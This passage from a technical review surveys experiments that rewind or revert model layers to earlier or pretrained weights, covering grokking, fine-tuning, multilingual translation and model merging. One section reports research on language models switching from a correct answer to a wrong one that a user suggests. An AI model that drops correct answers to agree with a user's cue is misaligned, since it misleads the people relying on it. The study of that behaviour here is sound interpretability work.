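Körner and colleagues divided the model into a bottom block (layers 0–9), an intermediate block (10–15) and a top block (16–23). Earlier research suggested that the bottom layers convert the input language into a shared representation and the top layers convert it into the output language. They combined final blocks with blocks from earlier checkpoints, without further training:

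| Final blocks | Blocks from the earlier checkpoint | Translation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom and top | Intermediate | 90% of its final value by 18.8 billion tokens, 98% by 25 billion |
| Bottom and intermediate | Top | About the same in the first half of training, slightly lower afterwards |
| Bottom | Intermediate and top | Some improvement over the earlier checkpoint |
| Intermediate | Bottom and top | No improvement |

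The first row is the final model with only its intermediate block rewound to halfway through training. This combination still reaches 90% of the final accuracy. Körner and colleagues conclude that the mechanism for translating words without shared tokens had largely formed by the halfway point, before it was visible in the model's own answers.

Just after the 11-billion-token mark, taking the rewound intermediate block from later checkpoints raised accuracy steeply, so the model does need this block, and the block learned something important around that time.

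The date doesn't distinguish the intermediate block from the top one. Rewinding the top block worked about equally well as far back as the middle of training, so both blocks were nearly ready at about the same time. Putting just the final bottom block into earlier checkpoints improved them, which suggests that this block lagged behind the others. It is also the largest of the three, with 10 of the 24 layers, so replacing it brings in more of the finished model.

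Another experiment links the bottom block to copying. Körner and colleagues halved the weights that compute attention values in layers 0 to 2. In the final model, this reduced exact copies from 2,203 to 964, while translation accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. The late changes in the bottom block may therefore have helped the model stop copying when it could already translate.

Swapping in the final bottom and top blocks raised accuracy by at most 30% of its final value. If this means percentage points of the final value, the 90% figure implies that the unmodified model at 18.8 billion tokens already had at least 60% of its final accuracy.

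These dates also depend on when training stopped. The model was still improving, and EuroLLM, a model of similar size trained on about a hundred times as much text, scored 61.1% on the same test. Longer training would raise the final accuracy, so the intermediate block might take longer to reach 90% of it.

### Dating layers by their weights

A simpler method is to record when each layer's weights approach their final values. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) does this for a three-layer transformer that predicts the output of a pseudorandom number generator, which produces numbers that look random but follow a fixed rule. The paper's generator updates a hidden 18-bit number by multiplication and addition, then scrambles it into a 9-bit output.

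Tao and Barkeshli measured the cosine distance between each layer's current and final weights at many points in a run of 400,000 steps. This distance is zero when the two point in the same direction. The embeddings approached their final direction first, and the deeper layers then began to change faster. Tao and Barkeshli also trained the network for 100,000 steps starting from a model that had already learned a 16-bit generator. In that run, the embeddings settled almost immediately and the deeper layers adapted straight away. They conclude that good embeddings shorten the period of slow progress.

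The pretrained model supplied the other layers too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the embeddings. In Gopalani and Hu's experiments, finished embeddings removed the plateau only when attention was also finished. In Eichin and colleagues' network, the final embedding was among the layers that improved earlier checkpoints, so it was still changing in useful ways late in training. These are different tasks, and the embeddings may come first for pseudorandom numbers. Swapping the final embeddings into earlier checkpoints would test whether the embeddings were limiting the rest of the network.

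The distance to the final weights can give a different date from the distance to the initial ones. Suppose a layer has two weights that start at $(0,0)$, reach $(3,4)$ at checkpoint $t$, and end at $(-3,4)$. At checkpoint $t$, the layer is 5 units from its initial weights, the same distance as at the end of training, so by that measure it has finished moving. But it is 6 units from its final weights, further than it was before training.

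The two dates can disagree even without such a detour. Random drift is enough. In a space with many dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras the distance travelled grows with the square root of the number of steps. If training has $T$ equal steps, then after $t$ of them

$$\|\theta_d^t - \theta_d^0\| \propto \sqrt{t}, \qquad \|\theta_d^T - \theta_d^t\| \propto \sqrt{T-t}.$$

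A quarter of the way through training, the layer is half as far from its initial weights as it will be at the end. It doesn't come within that same distance of its final weights until three quarters of the way through. Neither date is evidence about learning, because the layer moves at random throughout.

The distance to the final weights is the more relevant of the two for rewinding, because it measures how much the reset changes the weights. But a layer may become usable long before its weights settle.

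Cosine distance also makes layers hard to compare because it depends on the length of their starting weights. Suppose two layers have starting weights of length 10 and 1, and training moves each layer 5 units at right angles to those weights. The cosine distances between their starting and final weights are 0.11 and 0.80, so the first layer looks almost finished before training begins, although both have the same distance to travel.

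Strong weight decay, which often accompanies grokking, also makes the distance from initialization harder to interpret. With the settings of Eichin and colleagues, it multiplies every weight by 0.996 at each step, leaving only about 0.04% of the starting values after 1,939 steps. Every layer's distance from initialization therefore includes the removal of its random starting weights as well as any change from learning.

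Measurements of the whole network can't show when individual layers changed. *Grokfast* (2024), for example, tracks the average deviation from the initial weights in a transformer with 423,000 weights as it groks. The overall size of the weights may also change little during a transition. In one run in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), average test accuracy rose from 49% before grokking to 89% during it, while the norm of all the weights fell only from 17.52 to 16.80.

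*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) examines layers separately by fitting a power law to the spectrum of each weight matrix. From the exponents, it concludes that only some layers are well trained before grokking. The set of well-trained layers can vary greatly between runs. But the same kind of exponent failed to predict the effect of resets in GPT-2, so one would need resets to check whether the layers classed as well trained were ready.

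### Rewinding single layers across grokking

A limited search found no experiment that rewound layers one at a time across a grokking transition. The swap by Eichin and colleagues comes close, but it amounts to rewinding attention and Linear 1 together.

*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) tests the layers of a deeper network by skipping them at different stages of grokking. While the network was memorizing, the attention heads with the largest effect on its answers were scattered over all 48 layers. By step 100,000, after the network had generalized, these heads were concentrated in the first 16 and last 16 layers. At that point, skipping a block of the layers in between had almost no effect on accuracy.

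Like the late separation of ambient and critical layers in Conformers, this shows when the network came to rely on some layers more than others, but not when a layer reached weights that the final network could use. Skipping a layer also differs from rewinding it, because a rewound layer still adds to the signal, using its earlier weights.

The missing test would take little compute on the modular-addition transformer. One would rewind each layer to checkpoints between steps 800 and 1,939 and measure accuracy on the training and test sums separately, because rewinding a layer might preserve the memorized answers but break the general method. If the outer layers align last, rewinding the embedding or decoder to the middle of this period should lower test accuracy more than rewinding attention. If rewinding any single layer has little effect on accuracy, the late changes may be spread across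 several layers, and checking this would require rewinding layers in groups.

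## Reverting fine-tuned layers to their pretrained weights

Developers pretrain most language models on a large collection of text, then fine-tune them by continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. After fine-tuning, a researcher can revert a layer by restoring its pretrained weights. This undoes the layer's fine-tuning update, which is the change that fine-tuning made to its weights.

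Reverting a layer removes only the fine-tuning update and keeps what the layer learned in pretraining, whereas re-initializing it erases both. This is probably why resetting modules in the chest X-ray networks to their ImageNet weights hurt performance less than resetting them to random ones.

If reverting a layer lowers performance, the layer may have learned something useful in fine-tuning, or the other layers may have changed so that they no longer work well with its pretrained version. The pretrained model's score helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 40% to 60%. If reverting one layer gives 50%, either explanation could be right. If it gives 20%, a mismatch between layers must be part of the cause, because reverting every layer would give 40%. If it gives 65%, the layer's update was harming performance on this test.

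### Reverting early, middle and late layers

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a 32-layer language model, on factual questions, such as which country a town is in. They sorted the facts into five sets by how often the pretrained model could complete them, and fine-tuned a separate model on each set. They then restored four layers at a time to their pretrained weights. The first row of the table shows the accuracy of models fine-tuned on 240 questions. Restoring the middle layers gave nearly the same accuracy.

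| Layers restored | Never completed | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 58.0% | 59.3% | 59.1% | 54.0% |
| 0–3 | 9.8% | 21.6% | 53.8% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 4–7 | 57.1% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 59.4% | 53.7% |
| Any four-layer block in 8–27 | 55.1–55.6% | 57.8–58.0% | 59.0–59.5% | 59.1–59.2% | 53.1–54.0% |
| 28–31 | 57.6% | 58.0% | 34.7% | 50.8% | 47.3% |

Restoring any of the blocks between layers 8 and 27 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Restoring layers 0–3 reduced accuracy to below 22% in four of the five models. The fifth model, trained on facts with a completion rate of 25–50%, lost 5.6 points after restoring layers 0–3 but 24.6 points after restoring layers 28–31. All five models started from the same pretrained weights, so the choice of fine-tuning examples can change which layers are critical.

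Ye and colleagues don't say whether they restored every weight in a block or, as in their main experiment, only the most changed ones. If they restored only some of the weights, the middle layers may look safer to revert than they are.

The collapse also doesn't show that the early layers stored the facts. The models had learned to answer in a fixed format with special markers around the question, and this format was probably new to the pretrained model. When Ye and colleagues restored 60% of all weights, accuracy fell below 4% in every model, although the pretrained model could complete many of the same facts as ordinary sentences. These models had probably lost the ability to answer in the new format rather than the facts. The same may be true of the models with restored early layers.

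Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that the middle layers were the safest to replace. They swapped blocks of layers between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of the OLMo2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion weights. Replacing early or late layers lowered performance, while replacing middle layers sometimes improved it slightly.

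These effects were tiny. In one comparison with OLMo2-13B, replacing the first 20% of layers lowered the score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, by 0.1 points. Replacing the last 20% lowered it by 0.2 points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. Each difference is at most three questions in a thousand, so it could easily be due to chance, although the paper reports the same trend across datasets and models. The effects may be small partly because MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, which both versions of a layer can support. The questions Ye and colleagues used also required an answer format that the models learned in fine-tuning.

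### Update size as a predictor

Zhao and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each layer's attention weights, in Frobenius distance, to see whether some layers changed more than others. In OLMo2-13B, the distance was about 0.05 in the early layers. It rose steadily in the second half of the model and reached over 0.10 in the last layer.

The size of a layer's update didn't predict whether replacing it would do damage. The middle layers were the safest to replace. Replacing the early layers did harm, even though they had changed the least, and so did replacing the late ones.

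This is only weak evidence against distance as a predictor, because the swaps had such small effects. The distances also came from models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned themselves on another dataset, whereas the swaps used published models. They measured distance only for the attention weights, although the feed-forward parts hold most of the weights in a typical transformer layer.

Layers with larger updates did show larger differences in activations between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. For OLMo2-13B, the correlation between a layer's update size and the cosine similarity of its activations in the two models was −0.79. But a late layer's activations also reflect the updates to all the layers below it, so the differences would probably grow with depth even if every layer's update were the same size.

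Ye and colleagues used a different measure of size in their main experiment, which restored individual weights anywhere in the model. If a weight goes from $p_i$ to $s_i$ in fine-tuning, its relative change is

$$r_i = \frac{|s_i - p_i|}{|p_i|}.$$

They restored the weights with the largest relative change first. In models fine-tuned on 1,920 questions, restoring the top 20% of weights improved accuracy for all five training sets, by almost 10 points in one case. Those weights accounted for about 92% of the summed relative change, which is the basis for the paper's claim that up to 90% of the updates don't improve the model's knowledge.

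However, a weight can have a large relative change but move very little. If two weights both move by 0.0001, the relative change is 10 for one that started at 0.00001 and 0.01 for one that started at 0.01. The training used AdamW, a version of Adam, so different weights probably moved fairly similar distances. The weights with the largest relative change would then mostly be those that started close to zero. If every weight had moved equally far, restoring 20% of them would undo only 20% of the squared distance, not 90%.

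The rest of the experiment suggests that relative change is a poor guide to importance. Restoring 60% of the weights instead of 20% undid only about 7% more of the summed relative change but reduced accuracy from 55–62% to below 2%.

The gains from restoring weights also have to be compared with the results of training on fewer facts. The largest gain was in the model trained on 1,920 facts that the pretrained model could never complete. Restoring 40% of its weights raised accuracy from 45.0% to 55.4%, about the same accuracy as a model trained on only 240 such facts with no weights restored. In that case, restoring weights mainly undid the harm from the additional training.

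### Comprehension and translation depend on different layers

Whether a layer's update helps or harms can depend on the test. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, continued pretraining gemma-3-4b, a model with 4 billion weights and 34 layers, on 25 billion tokens of text in 32 languages. They then tested reading comprehension with Belebele, a multiple-choice test, and translation with FLORES. They scored translations from 0 to 100 with ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

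The additional training lowered average accuracy on Belebele from 69.9% to 60.2% but raised the average translation score from 33.3 to 53.7. Ahuja and Blevins then reverted six layers at a time, with these results:

| Layers reverted | Change on Belebele (points) | Change on FLORES (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.26 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.75 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.47 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.28 |
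| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.50 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.00 |

The opposite signs for layers 10–15 don't by themselves show that the two tasks use different layers. Training had lowered one score and raised the other, so reverting the whole model would also produce opposite signs. The sizes of the changes are more informative. Reverting layers 10–15 undid about 60% of the loss in comprehension but only about 17% of the gain in translation. For layers 27–32, the figures were about 4% and 90%. (The translation shares are approximate because the reversions were tested on a smaller selection of language pairs.)

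Reverting layers 5–10 improved both the comprehension and translation scores. The updates in these layers harmed comprehension without helping translation, at least when the rest of the model kept its fine-tuned weights.

The last two rows also suggest that the retrained final layer, 33, works poorly with the pretrained versions of the layers directly below it. Reverting layers 27–32 lowered the score by 18.5 points, while reverting layers 28–33 lowered it by only 8. Layer 27 alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because reverting layers 24–29 lowered the score by just 4.3 points.

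Reverting the same layers can have opposite effects on the same task in different models. Reverting layers 27–32 severely damaged the model that Ahuja and Blevins trained on all 32 languages, but it helped one of the five models they trained on single language families. This model, for Austronesian languages such as Javanese and Samoan, often produced no translation. The reversion reduced its share of empty answers from 57.5% to 7% and raised its translation score from 25.0 to 40.3. Part of the gain in score may be chance, because the unreverted model scored 29.7 in a second test.

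### Reversion and retention

A reversion tests whether the fine-tuned model depends on an update when all the other updates are present. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) combines it with the opposite test, retention, which keeps one group of updates and reverts all the others. Retention is a forward swap in which the earlier checkpoint is the pretrained model.

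If $A$ is accuracy, $\theta^0$ the pretrained model and $\theta^T$ the fine-tuned one, the two results for a group of weights $C$ are

$$\text{cost}(C) = A(\theta^T) - A(C\text{ reverted}), \qquad \text{recovery}(C) = \frac{A(\text{only }C\text{ kept}) - A(\theta^0)}{A(\theta^T) - A(\theta^0)}.$$

Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the last six image-processing blocks of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on four classification tasks. They repeated the flower classification task with a smaller CLIP model. They grouped weights by function across all six blocks, so these results don't describe individual layers. One group contains the attention weights that compute the values and convert their average into the attention part's output, and another contains the feed-forward weights.

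| Task | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | Attention values and output: cost in points | Attention values and output: recovery | Feed-forward: cost in points | Feed-forward: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6%, 98.5% | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Flowers | 78.7%, 99.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% |
| Satellite images | 47.0%, 97.7% | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1%, 74.3% | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% |
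| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7%, 97.4% | 3.0 | 44% | 12.4 | 81% |

On the chart task, reverting the attention updates had no effect on accuracy, yet keeping only those updates raised it from 13.6% to 82.2%. Liao and colleagues had expected these updates alone to recover at most a quarter of the gain, but the updates recovered more than that in every setting. An update can therefore contain something useful even if reverting it doesn't reduce accuracy.

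The margins of individual images can explain how the two tests disagree. Suppose the correct class has a margin of −5 before fine-tuning, and the attention and feed-forward updates each add 6, for a final margin of 7. Reverting either group keeps only the other group's update and leaves a margin of 1, so the answer stays correct. Either group is enough by itself, so neither is necessary. If each group added only 4, the final margin would be 3, but reverting either group would lower it to −1, so both would be necessary.

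In this example the contributions add up, so reverting a group removes the same share of the gain in margin as keeping only that group recovers. The chart results come fairly close to this. Reverting the attention updates lowered the average margin from 7.58 to 6.06. The average margin before fine-tuning was probably negative, since the pretrained model got 86% of the images wrong. If so, the reversion removed less than 20% of the gain. Keeping only the attention updates recovered between 22% and 28% of it, depending on the task. The two tests therefore differ much less in margin than in accuracy, where the figures on the chart task are 0% and 81%. Most of the disagreement seems to arise because accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive.

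Liao and colleagues also tested whether any group of weights of the same size would recover as much. They kept the fine-tuning updates for only a random sixth of the weights in each block, the same number as in the attention group. On the chart task, this recovered about 56% of the improvement in cross-entropy loss, versus 75% for the attention group. The useful changes are therefore spread widely but unevenly, since the attention group did better than all ten random selections in every setting.

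This comparison can't show whether the attention group did better because its weights had moved further, since the random selections matched it in number of weights but not in total distance moved. The updates were small in any case. On the chart task, the matrices that combine the value and output weights changed by about 1% of their original size on average.

### Where a behaviour sits and where the model learned it

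Researchers often locate a behaviour by knocking out part of a model, which means removing or replacing that part's output while the model runs. Knocking out a layer removes the effects of both its pretrained weights and its fine-tuning update, so it can show that a behaviour depends on the layer, but not whether the layer acquired this role in fine-tuning. Reverting the layer to its pretrained weights tests whether it did.

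Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used both methods to study why language models abandon correct answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue toward a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B." They counted how often a model that answered correctly without the cue switched to the suggested option. A common explanation is that models learn to switch from alignment training, in which developers train them to give answers people prefer.

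The knockouts replaced the output of individual attention heads with their output for the same question without the cue. In three of five models, replacing eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the switched answers, while replacing eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Replacing the output of the single most effective attention layer removed an average of 51% of the behaviour in pretrained models and 54% in aligned ones. This layer was the same before and after alignment in three of the five model pairs.

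Next, they reset the query and output weights of the most important heads in the aligned models to their pretrained values. The models still followed the cues about as often as before. Resetting one whole attention layer also had little effect. To check that copying weights could change the behaviour at all, they copied early layers from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained one, which then followed cues more often.

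Together, the tests suggest that the behaviour depends on these heads, but that the heads already worked this way before alignment. Researchers might have concluded from the knockout alone that alignment had created the behaviour in them.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. They restored only some of the heads' weights, and the restored heads still received signals from aligned layers below. Alignment may have changed these signals or other parts of the model, and their other experiments suggest that it did. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without cues made it follow cues in a chat format at least as often as a fully fine-tuned model. Adding a fixed vector to its activations at layer 12, without changing any weights, did the same. The pretrained model rarely answered correctly in this format, so part of what it gained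 may have been the ability to answer in a chat.

Gupta and colleagues then studied reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. In two models, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way toward the other's sensitivity to it. The weights responsible for the change may lie in lower layers, as with the attention scores copied between checkpoints of a single training run.

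### Reverting after training or freezing from the start

If a fine-tuned model works well with some of its layers reverted, it might be more efficient to freeze those layers at their pretrained weights and train only the rest, which could then adapt to the frozen ones. Bandarkar and Peng (2025) compared reverting layers with freezing them in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, using four language models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on English maths problems and tested them on different ones, also in English. The average accuracy was 78.4% before fine-tuning and 80.1% after fine-tuning all the weights.

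| Weights left at their pretrained values | Frozen during training | Trained, then reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| All attention weights, and the feed-forward weights of the first 6 and last 2 layers | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| First 8 and last 4 layers | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| First 6 and last 2 layers | 79.7% | 80.0% |

Training everything and reverting part afterwards was better in three cases and equal in one. The comparison is more direct than the one for ResNets, where Zhang and colleagues reset layers one at a time but froze them as a group. But the average difference across the four models was only 0.3 points on a 250-problem test, or about three answers out of 1,000.

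Bandarkar and Peng found a larger difference when they combined models. They wanted a model to solve maths problems in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, but had maths training data only in English. So they fine-tuned one copy of each model on maths and another on the target language, then joined the middle layers of the maths copy to the outer layers of the language copy. Average accuracy across the models and languages rose from 19.0% to 21.5% when they trained all the layers of both copies, but only to 20.4% when they froze the layers they would later discard.

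Bandarkar and Peng conclude that freezing some layers leads to worse updates in the others. One possible reason is that a model also learns things from the training data that are irrelevant to the test, such as the style of the answers. When all the layers are trainable, some of this learning may take place in layers that the researcher later reverts, whereas freezing those layers forces it into the remaining ones. The experiments don't test this explanation.

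In Ahuja and Blevins's multilingual models, the advantage of reverting layers over freezing them depends on the task. For the five language-family models, average accuracy on Belebele was 71.2% after reverting layers 10–15 and 71.1% with the same layers frozen during training. For translation, reverting layers 5–10 raised the average score from 44.1 to 45.2, while freezing them lowered it to 43.1. Reverting was clearly better for the Slavic, Germanic and Romance languages, and freezing was better for the Austronesian ones, where the models often failed to produce a translation.

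Freezing some layers can also work better than training all of them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. When they trained these matrices in only one of five equal segments of OLMo2-7B, accuracy on school maths problems reached 37.5%, compared with 28% when they trained them in every layer. Across the OLMo2 models, the best results came from segments between the two ends. These layers were also the safest to swap in finished models, so a layer that can be replaced after training can still be a good place to train. Zhao and colleagues didn't try training every layer and then removing the matrices outside the best segment, which would show whether reversion can achieve the same gain as freezing.
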